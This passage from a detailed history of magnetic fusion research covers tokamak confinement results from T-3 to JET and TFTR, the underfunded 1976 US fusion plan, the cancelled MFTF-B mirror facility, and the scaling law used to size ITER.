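| Density (nuclei per m³) | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ |
| Measured energy confinement time | 0.1 ms | 3 ms |
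| Bohm estimate | 0.1–0.3 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Triple product (keV s/m³) | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |

T-3 held its heat about 20 times longer than Bohm's formula predicted. Its electrons were about five times hotter than Model C's, which should have shortened confinement according to the same formula. Its triple product was 200 times Model C's, mostly because its confinement time was 30 times longer.

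Other accounts put the margin over Bohm differently. Smirnov gives a factor of about ten. Artsimovich's group reported 30 at Novosibirsk, and by 1969 he was telling Lubkin it was 100. The table Tuck published lists a time of 20 milliseconds for T-3, which would be over 100 times the Bohm estimate, but it doesn't specify whether this was for heat or particles. All these figures contradict Bohm's formula as a general rule, but the differences between them affect how close T-3 seems to a reactor, which physicists thought would need between 100 and 1,000 times the Bohm value. On Wurzel and Hsu's more conservative figures, T-3's triple product was still about 150,000 times too small for ignition.

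T-3's success also did not show that the stellarator was a bad idea. Harold Furth of Princeton later argued that Model C had been "simply too skinny". A thin ring can carry only a small heating current before the plasma becomes unstable, and Model C's ring was 20 times wider than its tube. When Princeton removed the helical windings to turn it into a tokamak, the plasma could be almost three times as thick. Model C's shape and size therefore probably caused some of the heat loss that had looked like a law of nature.

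### The loss that remained

T-3 held its heat longer than Bohm's formula predicted, but not nearly as long as classical theory predicted. By then theorists had corrected the classical prediction for the machine's ring shape. The magnetic field in a ring is stronger on the inner side, and it reflects some of the particles that approach. These particles bounce back and forth on the outer side along banana-shaped paths, which are much wider than the small circles they make around a field line. A collision can therefore move them much further across the field. The corrected theory, called neoclassical theory, predicts substantially larger losses than the classical one. Even so, Smirnov reports that electrons in the Soviet tokamaks lost heat tens of times faster than neoclassical theory predicted. Physicists call the excess loss anomalous transport.

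Most of the heat loss comes from turbulence, much of it driven by the temperature difference between the centre and the edge. Suppose a small patch on the outer side of the ring becomes slightly hotter than the plasma around it. In a curved magnetic field, nuclei drift slowly up or down, electrons drift the opposite way, and hotter particles drift faster. Positive and negative charge therefore build up on opposite sides of the patch. The electric field between them pushes hot plasma outward from the centre and draws colder plasma inward, which increases the original temperature difference. If the temperature falls steeply enough towards the edge, these disturbances grow into swirling eddies that carry heat out.

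The size of the eddies largely determines how much heat escapes. If they stretched across the whole plasma, the loss would be close to Bohm's. If they are about as small as the circles that the nuclei trace, a common estimate multiplies Bohm's rate by the radius of those circles divided by the plasma's radius. In the 2-metre reactor plasma, the circles have a radius of about 3.5 millimetres, so heat escapes roughly 570 times more slowly and confinement lasts about 2 seconds instead of 3.7 milliseconds. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, enough to decide whether a plasma ignites, but it shows how a turbulent plasma can still hold its heat long enough.

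Theorists had foreseen some of this. Spitzer had warned of oscillations in 1951, and in 1961 the Soviet physicists Leonid Rudakov and Roald Sagdeev showed that a temperature gradient could by itself make a magnetised plasma unstable. But such a calculation shows only that a small disturbance will start to grow, not how large the eddies become or how much heat they carry. Physicists had to learn from experiments that stellarators leaked at about Bohm's rate, that tokamaks leaked much more slowly, and that electrons lost much more heat than neoclassical theory predicted. Smirnov wrote in 2009 that it was still impossible to calculate a tokamak's heat loss from first principles, so designers relied on formulas fitted to results from earlier machines.

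Artsimovich told Tuck that letting theorists dictate which experiments to build had been disastrous for some laboratories, and that it was better to build machines that pushed into unknown conditions and let theorists explain the results. He also objected to treating Bohm's formula as a law just because stellarators obeyed it. Measured confinement times support him on both points. Model C fell far short of theoretical calculations, and tokamaks did much better than extrapolation from Model C had suggested.

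### The move to tokamaks and the return of stellarators

Princeton converted Model C into a tokamak, the ST, which matched T-3's results within about six months. Other laboratories in the United States, France, Japan and Germany also adopted the design. Wurzel and Hsu's tables list triple products of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ for the ST in 1972, 1.3 × 10¹⁸ for the French TFR in 1974 and 3.2 × 10¹⁸ for Princeton's larger PLT in 1976, which was 160 times T-3's value seven years earlier.

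A few groups kept working on stellarators, which can run continuously and avoid the violent collapses that can occur when a tokamak's current becomes too large. Early stellarators still used a current to heat the plasma, and researchers lost the plasma whenever they switched the current off. In 1980, a team at Garching in Germany solved this problem on Wendelstein VII-A, a stellarator as thin for its size as Model C. They heated the plasma with beams of fast atoms and gradually strengthened the field from the helical coils as the current fell. *Garching shows stellarators may be good after all* (1980) reports that the energy confinement time rose from 5 to 20 milliseconds once the current was off.

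Stellarators also had a problem of their own because their twisted fields lack a tokamak's symmetry. Particles that bounce back and forth in these fields can drift steadily outward until they escape. The designers of Wendelstein 7-X, a much larger stellarator in Greifswald in northern Germany, used computers to find coil shapes that would reduce this loss. In December 2017, the machine held a plasma at 3.5 keV with an energy confinement time of 0.22 seconds, about 2,000 times Model C's. The plasma's triple product of 6.2 × 10¹⁹ was still the highest for any stellarator in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 tables. Ignition needs a triple product about 50 times as large and a temperature above 4.3 keV, the ideal ignition temperature. The best tokamak shot, on TFTR in 1995, had a triple product about 13 times that of Wendelstein 7-X.

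## The 1976 US fusion plan and its dates for a demonstration plant

By 1976 tokamaks had improved greatly on T-3, and the oil crisis had made the US government willing to pay for new sources of energy. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's table *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* shows the US magnetic fusion budget rising from $40 million in 1973 to $316 million in 1977. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran the programme, worked out what a demonstration plant would cost and how soon it could start. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) sets out five levels of effort, four of which lead to a plant between 1990 and 2005. The money it called for never came, so the plan can be used to test the claim that fusion is late because of a lack of funding.

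### Five levels of effort

The planning committee, under Stephen Dean, left the government to decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend. The committee drew up five paths, which it called Logics, and published yearly budgets for four of them in 1978 dollars.

| Path | Demonstration plant | Budget in 1983 | Highest yearly budget | Total from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort | Perhaps never | – | – | – |
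| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $389 million | $855 million (2000) | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $715 million | $1,041 million (1995) | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $836 million | $1,329 million (1990) | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $2,196 million | $2,196 million (1983) | $20.1 billion |

On the lowest path, research would continue at whatever level the government chose. The planners warned that at this pace a practical fusion power system "might never be built".

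Among the three middle paths, reaching a demonstration plant in 2005 costs $1.5 billion more than reaching one in 1993. All three include the same $2.6 billion of tokamak construction, but the slower path has more years of laboratory running costs. The maximum path costs the most because it includes almost twice as much construction.

ERDA worked out the aggressive path in the most detail. Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) would start in 1981. A machine to test ignition or serve as a prototype reactor would follow in 1985, then an experimental reactor producing net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration plant in 1998. Each machine after TFTR would take six or seven years from the first design funding to operation, and design of the next would begin as it started up.

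These dates depended on experimental results as well as funding. In 1979 the programme was to rate the tokamak results as good, fair or poor. Under the same aggressive budget, an optimistic outcome would bring the plant forward to 1995 and a pessimistic one would delay it to 2005. If the rating was poor, the plan set no date and called for another assessment in 1982.

The planners had good reason to allow for surprises. Electrons in tokamaks had reached temperatures of 1 to 2 keV, and a reactor needed about 10 keV. Experimenters were heating their plasmas with about 0.3 megawatts of fast atoms, while TFTR would use 20 megawatts and a reactor perhaps 100. Nobody yet knew how well a tokamak would hold its heat at these higher powers.

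### The 1980 Act and the budgets that followed

Congress made building a demonstration plant national policy in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which President Carter signed that October. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), Dean regards the Act as the 1976 plan written into law. The Act called for an engineering device with a burning plasma by 1990 and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". It did not require the plant to compete with other sources of electricity on price.

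Congress stated in the Act that progress was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". But the Department of Energy, which had taken over ERDA's work, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

The Act called for budget increases of 25 per cent in both 1982 and 1983, and for a doubling within seven years, not counting inflation. It left the actual sums to yearly legislation. *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, compared the planned and actual budgets. The planned increases would have raised the budget from $394 million in 1981 to $616 million in 1983, but it was $466 million. By 1988 it should have been $788 million, but PPPL's table gives $331 million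 for that year.

Even the growth in the Act was modest by the standards of the 1976 plan. Doubling the 1981 budget by 1988 would have raised it to about $610 million in 1978 dollars, close to the $572 million of the moderate path, whose plant would start in 2005, and well below the $879 million of the aggressive path. Larger increases after 1988 might have closed some of the gap, but the Act did not specify any.

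Converting PPPL's figures to 1978 dollars shows how far actual spending fell behind.

| Fiscal year | Moderate path ($ million) | Aggressive path ($ million) | Actual budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1980 | 329 | 527 | 297 |
| 1983 | 389 | 715 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 229 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 166 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 105 |

The programme was slightly ahead of the moderate path until 1979 and behind it in every later year. From 1978 to 1998 it received about $4.6 billion, or 30 per cent of what the aggressive path required.

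Fusion at first did better than other energy research under President Reagan. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, notes that the administration's first budget raised the fusion request from $396 million to $460 million while cutting the renewable energy request by almost two thirds. Fusion funding began to fall steeply in 1985. For 1996 Congress provided about 40 per cent less than the Department of Energy had requested and told it to concentrate on the underlying science. The restructured programme had no target date for a plant.

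The department had abandoned the Act's schedule long before then. By early 1983 it had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant, citing its budget. It planned to build a single test reactor of intermediate performance and leave the rest to industry. Industry representatives told GAO that they would not commit large sums until a prototype had demonstrated commercial feasibility.

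### MFTF-B, the machine that never ran

Dean writes that managers tried to protect the tokamak by cutting other magnetic designs. The most expensive project cut was the Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

A magnetic mirror is a straight tube with a stronger magnetic field at each end, which reflects most of the approaching particles. The design's main weakness was that some particles still escape along the field lines. ERDA reported in 1976 that recent mirror reactor designs had a scientific gain of only 1.0 to 1.1, and it wanted two or three times as much. MFTF-B was a tandem mirror, which uses a smaller mirror at each end as a plug.

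The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B) had a vacuum vessel 58 metres long and the world's largest set of superconducting magnets. It cost $372 million, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. In 1985, Karpenko's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)* projected that it would begin operating in 1988 and approach the plasma conditions for breakeven. Some 300 people attended its dedication on 21 February 1986. The Department of Energy shut it down the same day, before anyone had run it, according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*.

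Accounts of the reason differ. Livermore blames falling budgets and declining interest in alternative energy, and the magnetic fusion budget did drop by 16 per cent that year. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* says the department preferred "more promising tokamak designs". A former tokamak physicist disputes this in LastTechAge's *The MFTF-B story* (2013), saying there was never a performance contest between mirrors and tokamaks.

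Both money and physics probably contributed to the closure of MFTF-B. A department that had to close something would naturally choose the design with the weaker results. But GAO had found in 1983 that lower funding was one reason mirrors lagged, and the former head of the fusion office put the gap at three years or more. The department had told GAO that it would test both designs under reactor conditions before choosing one. By closing MFTF-B, it gave up the chance to find out whether the tandem mirror worked at that scale.

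### Was fusion late because nobody paid for it?

Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that funding explains the missed dates. He says governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history, and that budgets rose and fell with the price of oil.

The 1976 plan largely supports him. ERDA predicted a plant in 1998 only if the government spent about $15.5 billion and the physics went reasonably well. The government spent less than a third of that amount. Counting 1998 as a failed forecast ignores the funding condition. With the money it received, the programme couldn't have built the plant, because it couldn't afford any of the three large tokamaks that were supposed to follow TFTR.

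Lack of funds also led the department to stop building a facility in Richland, Washington, that would have tested materials under the intense neutron bombardment a reactor's inner wall has to survive for years. The head of the department's research office told GAO that the facility could have gathered the necessary data in three to five years, while the existing neutron source would need 500 to 2,000 years.

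Lack of funding is a weaker explanation for the whole delay, because the physics also turned out worse than the planners had hoped. In June 1980 a review panel under S. J. Buchsbaum declared the programme ready to explore the engineering of fusion. Soon afterwards, experiments showed that tokamaks hold their heat less well under strong heating. On the aggressive path, engineers would have started designing the ignition machine in 1979, before these results were known. Full funding might therefore have paid for a machine too small to ignite.

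Each increase in funding also saves less time than the last. The maximum path would have cost $9.4 billion by the end of 1983, 2.7 times as much as the aggressive path, to have the plant eight years earlier. Engineers can build several machines at once, but they can't use results from experiments that haven't been run. GAO similarly wrote that the programme could not move in an orderly way from one phase to the next until researchers understood how to heat and confine the plasma and keep it clean.

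ERDA probably underestimated the cost as well. It allowed $1.2 billion for building the demonstration plant, or about $2.7 billion in 2000 dollars. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, puts the construction cost of ITER, which will not generate electricity, at €20 billion, four times the original estimate. Splitting the work among many countries makes a project more expensive, so the comparison exaggerates ERDA's error. Even so, the plan might well have needed more than the full $15.5 billion.

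Fumento cites projects like ITER to argue that fusion can't simply be forced into being. ITER's schedule has slipped by years despite its budget, and so has the National Ignition Facility's. That laser cost at least $4 billion instead of the planned $1 billion and missed its original ignition target of 2010. It reached ignition in 2022, after the government had funded it through a decade of disappointing results. Its history is evidence that generous funding may not bring quick results but that steady funding can eventually work.

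ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in staff time. If that share had held, and staff had cost the same everywhere, the world would have spent about $14 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1998, nearly the cost of the aggressive path. This estimate is crude, and much of the money went to separate programmes that built similar machines, but it suggests that the lack of a single programme able to pay for the next step mattered as much as the total spent.

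It is also unclear whether the plant would have been worth building. Dean still thought in 2004 that a timely commitment could bring fusion power to the grid, but he conceded that the tokamak was "cumbersome" as a power plant because its ring shape makes construction and maintenance difficult. Fumento quotes Robert Hirsch, who had started the planning in December 1975, as writing forty years later that tokamak power "will almost certainly be a commercial failure".

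Nobody tried the aggressive path, so we can't know how much of the delay it would have removed. Full funding would probably have brought better materials data and a serious attempt at ignition before the end of the century. Dean believes that a compact ignition tokamak proposed for the early 1990s would have succeeded. A plant by 1998 required much more, since three successive machines had to work on schedule and ERDA's cost estimates had to be accurate.

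Money and technical progress also affected each other, so it is hard to divide the blame between them. Cheap oil led to budget cuts that had nothing to do with plasma physics. But when the ITER partners failed to move from design to construction in the 1990s, largely for financial reasons, Congress lost patience with the delay and cut the American programme further.

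## TFTR, JT-60U and JET: the closest tokamaks have come to breakeven

The large tokamaks TFTR at Princeton, the Joint European Torus (JET) at Culham in England, and JT-60 in Japan were designed in the 1970s to bring magnetic fusion to breakeven or close to it. TFTR's designers aimed for a gain of 1 with D-T fuel. *High Fusion Performance from Deuterium-Tritium Plasmas in JET* (Keilhacker, Gibson and colleagues, 1998) lists producing fusion's helium nuclei and studying how well they heat the plasma among JET's original objectives. JT-60, later upgraded to JT-60U, did not use tritium, so its team sought conditions that would give breakeven if the fuel were D-T. The highest gain measured on any of the three was 0.64, on JET in 1997.

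### Why more heating did not raise the gain

As the plasma in a tokamak gets hotter, its electrical resistance falls, so the current heats it less. The large machines therefore relied mainly on beams of fast atoms for heating. If the confinement time had stayed the same, quadrupling the heating power would have quadrupled the stored heat. Fusion power grows roughly as the square of the stored heat, so it would have risen sixteenfold and the gain fourfold.

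Experiments in the early 1980s showed that confinement gets worse as heating increases. Physicists call this state L-mode, for low confinement. *Results from Deuterium-Tritium Tokamak Confinement Experiments* (Hawryluk, 1997) gives a formula, fitted to tokamaks worldwide, in which the confinement time is inversely proportional to the square root of the heating power. Quadrupling the heating then only doubles the stored heat. Fusion power rises fourfold, the same as the heating, so the gain doesn't improve. In some TFTR experiments, the confinement time of the bulk plasma fell faster, in inverse proportion to the heating power raised to the power of 0.7. Quadrupling the heating would then cut the gain by about 40 per cent.

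Turbulence probably explains most of the effect. Extra heating makes the temperature fall slightly more steeply from the centre to the edge, which strengthens the turbulent eddies that carry most of the extra heat out. Hawryluk reports that simulations based on this idea reproduced how TFTR's confinement changed with current and heating power, but that they needed the measured temperature near the edge as an input. Because the steepness stays nearly fixed, a plasma with a cold edge can't have a very hot centre.

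### H-mode and its edge bursts

In 1982 Fritz Wagner's team at the ASDEX tokamak in Garching found that a strongly heated plasma could jump to a state, now called H-mode, with roughly twice the confinement time. No theory had predicted it. In H-mode, a thin insulating layer forms at the edge of the plasma and keeps the edge hotter, which allows a hotter centre. The leading explanation is that neighbouring bands of plasma at the edge flow at different speeds and tear turbulent eddies apart.

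Physicists still had no complete theory of H-mode fifteen years later. On JET, the temperature rose throughout the plasma so soon after the jump to H-mode that a change at the edge alone could not explain it. Confinement in H-mode also still worsens as heating power increases, though it starts from a higher level.

The insulating layer can collapse for up to a thousandth of a second, release a burst of heat and particles, and then form again. These collapses, called edge-localised modes (ELMs), are a serious problem for a reactor because each one suddenly increases the heat striking the vessel's components. Experimenters can suppress ELMs for a while, which improves confinement further, but the pressure at the edge keeps building until a larger instability ends the ELM-free period. JET set its fusion power records during such periods.

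### TFTR: good confinement or full power

TFTR took a different route. Its plasma rested against a carbon surface, the limiter, which released deuterium and carbon that spoiled confinement. In the mid-1980s the Princeton team found that cleaning the limiter thoroughly produced plasmas they called supershots, in which confinement stayed about constant as the heating power rose. The nuclei in these plasmas were two to four times hotter than the electrons. This favours fusion because the reaction rate depends on the nuclei's temperature, not the electrons'. A reactor plasma, however, would be dense enough to bring the two temperatures close together.

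In 1993 TFTR became the first tokamak to run on equal parts of deuterium and tritium. It reached its highest fusion power in autumn 1994, producing 10.7 megawatts from 39.6 megawatts of beam heating, a gain of 0.27. The beam heating was about twice that in the 1976 plan.

*TFTR DT experiments* (Strachan, Batha and colleagues, 1997) describes what limited the machine's fusion power. Coating the limiter with lithium improved confinement, but the best-confined plasmas became unstable and collapsed when the beams exceeded 15 megawatts. To use full beam power, the team had to use less lithium and accept worse confinement. Above 30 megawatts, the limiter also began to release more gas. If the best-confined plasmas had stayed stable at full beam power, fusion power would have been two to four times higher, for a gain of about 0.5 to 1.1.

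Strachan and colleagues thought that any one of three changes might have brought TFTR to breakeven. The first was a new type of beam that would put all its power into full-energy particles, since about half of TFTR's beam power went into slower ones that produced little fusion. The second was for the plasma to be as stable, relative to the strength of the magnetic field, in a strong field as it was in a weak one. The third was to cool the magnet coils with liquid nitrogen and raise the field from TFTR's 5 to 6 tesla to 8 tesla. The stronger field could have roughly doubled the pressure the plasma could hold, and fusion power grows as the square of the pressure. TFTR closed in April 1997, the year after Congress's deep cut to fusion funding, before anyone could test these estimates.

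### JET's record and the heat still going in

JET had used tritium first, in November 1991. With only 11 per cent tritium in the fuel, it produced a peak of 1.7 megawatts and a gain of 0.12. The team kept the experiment small because neutrons make the vessel radioactive and people had to work inside it three months later.

On 31 October 1997 JET produced 16.1 megawatts of fusion power from 25.7 megawatts of heating power, a gain of 0.62. Another shot that day peaked at 0.64. Many popular accounts give 0.67, which is 16 megawatts divided by 24.

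The record plasma did not reach a steady state. Its fusion power rose until an instability near the edge, followed by a giant ELM, stopped the increase. The heating was then switched off to limit the number of neutrons. The shot released 13.8 megajoules in total, less than one second's output at peak power.

Because the plasma was still heating up, there are two ways to calculate its confinement time. Keilhacker and colleagues report that just before the instability, the plasma held 12.0 megajoules of heat and was absorbing 23.5 megawatts. Of this power, 10.3 megawatts raised the stored heat and 13.2 megawatts replaced escaping heat. Dividing the stored heat by the escaping power gives 0.91 seconds, while dividing it by all the absorbed power gives 0.51 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu note that the JET and JT-60 teams used the first method and the TFTR team used the second. They apply the second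 to every magnetic machine so that a gain of 1 means the same thing whether or not the plasma is still heating up.

The choice also affects the gain. If some smaller losses are also counted, JET would have needed about 14.6 megawatts of outside heating to hold the plasma steady at that moment, when its fusion power was 14.2 megawatts. Keilhacker and colleagues therefore report a second gain of 0.95, give or take 0.17. This is an estimate of what JET would have achieved if it could have sustained that condition, which the instabilities prevented.

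About 61 per cent of the fusion power at that point was thermonuclear. The rest came from fast beam nuclei striking other nuclei, the kind of reaction that had misled the ZETA team. JET's researchers expected these reactions and calculated their share, but a reactor that mostly heats itself would get much less power from them.

JET also showed directly that the helium nuclei produced by fusion heat the plasma as theory predicts. Ignition depends on this self-heating. The team varied the proportion of tritium in otherwise similar shots, and the electrons were hottest when the helium heating was strongest. With 1.3 megawatts of helium heating, the central electron temperature rose by about 1.3 keV.

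### JT-60U's equivalent gain

In the late 1990s the JT-60U team reported an "equivalent" gain above 1 from plasmas that contained only deuterium. They measured the temperature and density, calculated how much fusion power a D-T plasma would produce in the same conditions, and compared the result with the heating power. The plasmas never produced that much fusion power. D-T fuel yields about 210 times as much fusion power as deuterium in JET-like conditions, so a deuterium plasma with an equivalent gain of 1 would have an actual gain of about 0.005.

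The conversion from deuterium is fairly reliable. When JET ran similar shots with both fuels, the ratio of their fusion powers was within 10 per cent of the predicted 210, although TFTR's results agreed less well. The treatment of transient heating can matter more. JT-60's method subtracts the power that is still warming the plasma, and a similar subtraction raises JET's record gain from 0.62 to 0.95. Before 1997, simulations based on JET's deuterium shots had suggested a transient gain of about 1. The D-T experiment roughly confirmed this on a comparable definition, but the ordinary gain was still well below breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu exclude equivalent gains from their chart of scientific gain and count only fusion energy that an experiment released.

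### Long pulses instead of records

The 1997 campaign also included a steadier H-mode plasma. *Deuterium-Tritium Operation in Magnetic Confinement Experiments* (1998) reports that it produced 4 megawatts for five seconds and released 22 megajoules in all. That was more energy than the record-power shot released, at a quarter of the power.

In its last D-T campaigns, JET released 59 megajoules in one shot in 2021, at a gain of 0.33, and 69 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours) in one shot in 2023, at a gain of 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu explain that these campaigns aimed to sustain long pulses and develop ways of running ITER, not to break records for gain or triple product. *Stable Deuterium-Tritium burning plasmas with improved confinement* (2023) describes one useful result, a stable plasma that lost much less energy with D-T fuel than with deuterium.

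In 1997 about 30 per cent of the tritium that entered JET stayed in the vessel, much of it probably trapped in carbon films, and 17 per cent remained after two months of running on other gases. A power plant that has to breed its own tritium could not sustain such losses. *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025) notes that by 2021 JET had a beryllium wall and a tungsten divertor, the part of the vessel that receives the plasma's exhaust. JET's later gains therefore came from a more reactor-like machine as well as from longer pulses.

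### The growth of the triple product

Wurzel and Hsu's tables show how the tokamak record rose from T-3 to TFTR.

| Machine | Date | Temperature of the nuclei (keV) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| TFR | 1974 | 0.95 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| PLT | 1976 | 1.5 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | November 1991 | 18.6 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
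| TFTR | February 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The record grew about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years on average. No tokamak in the tables, which run to August 2025, has beaten TFTR since.

The record doubled about every 11 months between 1969 and 1978, but only every 3.4 years from 1978 to 1995, and in the last three of those years it rose by only 30 per cent. In 1995, someone extrapolating the average rate since 1969 would have expected a tokamak to reach the ignition value of 3 × 10²¹ in 1998, or in 2001 if they used the slower rate since 1978.

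JET reached a much higher gain than TFTR, but TFTR holds this record, mainly because its nuclei were hotter. JET's record shot of 1997 had a triple product of 4.7 × 10²⁰ by Wurzel and Hsu's method. Its density times confinement time was 1.7 × 10¹⁹, almost the same as TFTR's 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but its nuclei were at 28 keV and TFTR's were at 43 keV. From 28 to 43 keV, the heat a plasma must hold rises by more than half, while its reactivity rises by only about 30 per cent. The simple formula for gain gives about 0.6 for both plasmas, although TFTR's triple product is nearly 70 per cent higher.

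TFTR's measured gain in its triple-product record shot was only 0.16, so temperature can't fully explain the gap. The formula applies the central temperature and density to the entire plasma, but in supershots both peaked sharply at the centre, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

Even the triple-product record depends on how confinement time is calculated. Excluding the power that goes into warming up the plasma, Keilhacker and colleagues put JET's record shot at 8.7 × 10²⁰ and another type of JET plasma at about 10²¹. Both exceed TFTR's figure in the table, but that figure would also rise under the same method.

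### Why the record has stood since 1995

The lack of a larger machine is probably the main reason. Greater size and a stronger magnetic field both improve confinement, and the earlier records mostly came from new machines that were larger or had stronger fields. None of the later tokamaks with measured results in Wurzel and Hsu's tables is larger than JET. Apart from JET, the best result since 2000 came from Alcator C-Mod, a compact machine at MIT, which reached about a tenth of TFTR's record in 2016. When Hawryluk wrote in 1997, an international team was already designing ITER to be about three times as large as TFTR or JET in each dimension, but ITER has yet to operate.

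JET's 2021 campaign used more heating than its 1997 record shot but produced less fusion power, because the team wanted plasmas that would last. This change in aims is a weaker explanation for the years just after 1997, when reaching breakeven would still have been a major achievement.

There is also good evidence that the existing machines were close to their limits. Instabilities stopped both TFTR and JET before they ran out of heating power. JET's team concluded that reaching a gain of 1 in such short-lived plasmas would take a significant improvement in confinement or reactivity, but that a modest improvement would be enough if they could overcome the instabilities. The Princeton team's proposed changes likewise suggest that TFTR's particular beams and magnets limited its performance. If both teams were right, the plateau was due to the size and equipment of 1980s machines, and a larger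 or stronger-field tokamak should pass it, though only building one can confirm this.

The triple product also doesn't capture some of the progress made during the plateau, because it does not depend on pulse length. A plasma that collapses after a moment can have a higher triple product than one that burns steadily for several seconds. JET's 2021 plasmas had a triple product of about 2 × 10²⁰, a quarter of TFTR's record, but they ran much more like a power plant would have to.

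## Sizing ITER: extrapolating confinement from smaller tokamaks

ITER, under construction in southern France, is the larger tokamak that fusion researchers expect to pass the records of TFTR and JET. No theory could reliably predict its energy confinement time, so its designers chose its size by fitting a formula to measurements from smaller tokamaks and extrapolating. They did this for two designs. The first had a major radius (the distance from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma) of 8.1 metres and was supposed to ignite. The second, which is now being built, has a major radius of 6.2 metres, about twice JET's, and a target gain of 10.

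### Fitting a formula to many tokamaks

Researchers derive a confinement scaling law from a database in which each entry describes one plasma at one moment, giving its confinement time, current, magnetic field, density, heating power, size and shape. They usually assume that the confinement time is a constant multiplied by some power of each of the other quantities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each exponent becomes the slope of a straight line. Suppose doubling the current raised the confinement time from 0.10 to 0.19 seconds while nothing else changed. The exponent for current would then be log 1.9 divided by log 2, or 0.93. In real data many quantities change at once, so researchers use regression to find the constant and exponents that minimize the total squared error.

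*ITER Physics Basis* (1998), the project's review of the physics behind the first design, explains that this method is appealing because the measurements already include the effects of every process that carries heat out of a plasma, whether or not anyone understands it. But using a simple power law amounts to assuming that one kind of turbulence controls the whole plasma, and the centre and the edge probably behave differently.

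In 1984, Robert Goldston of Princeton proposed an influential early law in which the confinement time of a strongly heated plasma rises in proportion to the current and falls as the square root of the heating power. *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement*, written after a 1989 workshop at Garching, used data from 13 tokamaks to produce the ITER89-P law, which has the same dependence on heating power. Both laws describe L-mode, the low-confinement state. ITER's designers planned to use H-mode, so specialists began a separate H-mode database in 1989 with six tokamaks and had extended it to 12 by 1997.

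The law that ITER's designers adopted, IPB98(y,2), is a fit to 1,310 entries from nine of those tokamaks:

τ = 0.0562 × I⁰·⁹³ × B⁰·¹⁵ × P⁻⁰·⁶⁹ × n⁰·⁴¹ × M⁰·¹⁹ × R¹·⁹⁷ × (a/R)⁰·⁵⁸ × κ⁰·⁷⁸

The confinement time τ is in seconds. The table gives the other units, the effect of doubling each quantity, and the factor each contributes for ITER.

| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on τ | ITER's value | Factor for ITER |
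|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current, I | 0.93 | × 1.9 | 15 million amperes | 12.4 |
| Magnetic field, B | 0.15 | × 1.1 | 5.3 tesla | 1.28 |
| Loss power, P | −0.69 | × 0.62 | 87 megawatts | 0.0459 |
| Density, n | 0.41 | × 1.3 | 10.1 × 10¹⁹ per m³ | 2.58 |
| Average mass of the fuel nuclei, M | 0.19 | × 1.1 | 2.5 atomic mass units | 1.19 |
| Major radius, R | 1.97 | × 3.9 | 6.2 metres | 36.4 |
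| Plasma radius / major radius, a/R | 0.58 | × 1.5 | 2.0/6.2 = 0.323 | 0.519 |
| Elongation, κ | 0.78 | × 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.51 |

Size has the strongest effect. Doubling every dimension of the ring nearly quadruples the confinement time, and doubling the current nearly doubles it. The magnetic field has little effect by itself, but a stronger field allows a larger current. A fatter ring (larger a/R), a taller cross-section (larger κ) and a denser plasma all lengthen the confinement time. A plasma of heavier nuclei holds heat slightly better, which the simplest turbulence theories do not explain. Only heating power shortens the confinement time, and it does so more steeply than in the L-mode laws, so doubling the power raises the stored heat by only 24 per cent.

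### The prediction for ITER

Multiplying the last column by 0.0562 gives a confinement time of 3.6 seconds. This has to be long enough for the design conditions given in *The Physics of ITER-FEAT* (Campbell, 2000). ITER would produce 400 megawatts of fusion power with 40 megawatts of outside heating. Helium nuclei would add 80 megawatts of heating, for a total of 120. Radiation from the hot centre would carry away about 33 megawatts, which ITER's designers subtract before using the formula, and the remaining 87 megawatts would leak out through the plasma. At the design's density, temperature and volume, the plasma would hold about 320 megajoules of heat. Dividing 320 by 87 gives a required confinement time of 3.7 seconds, so the law predicts about what the design needs.

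If confinement fell 20 per cent short, ITER's gain would drop from 10 to roughly 4, assuming outside heating stays at 40 megawatts and radiation at 33. Fusion power grows roughly as the square of the stored heat, so even with the same total heating, the gain would fall by 36 per cent, to 6.4. But two thirds of ITER's heating comes from fusion itself, so less fusion means less heating, which cools the plasma and reduces fusion further, until fusion power settles at about 150 megawatts.

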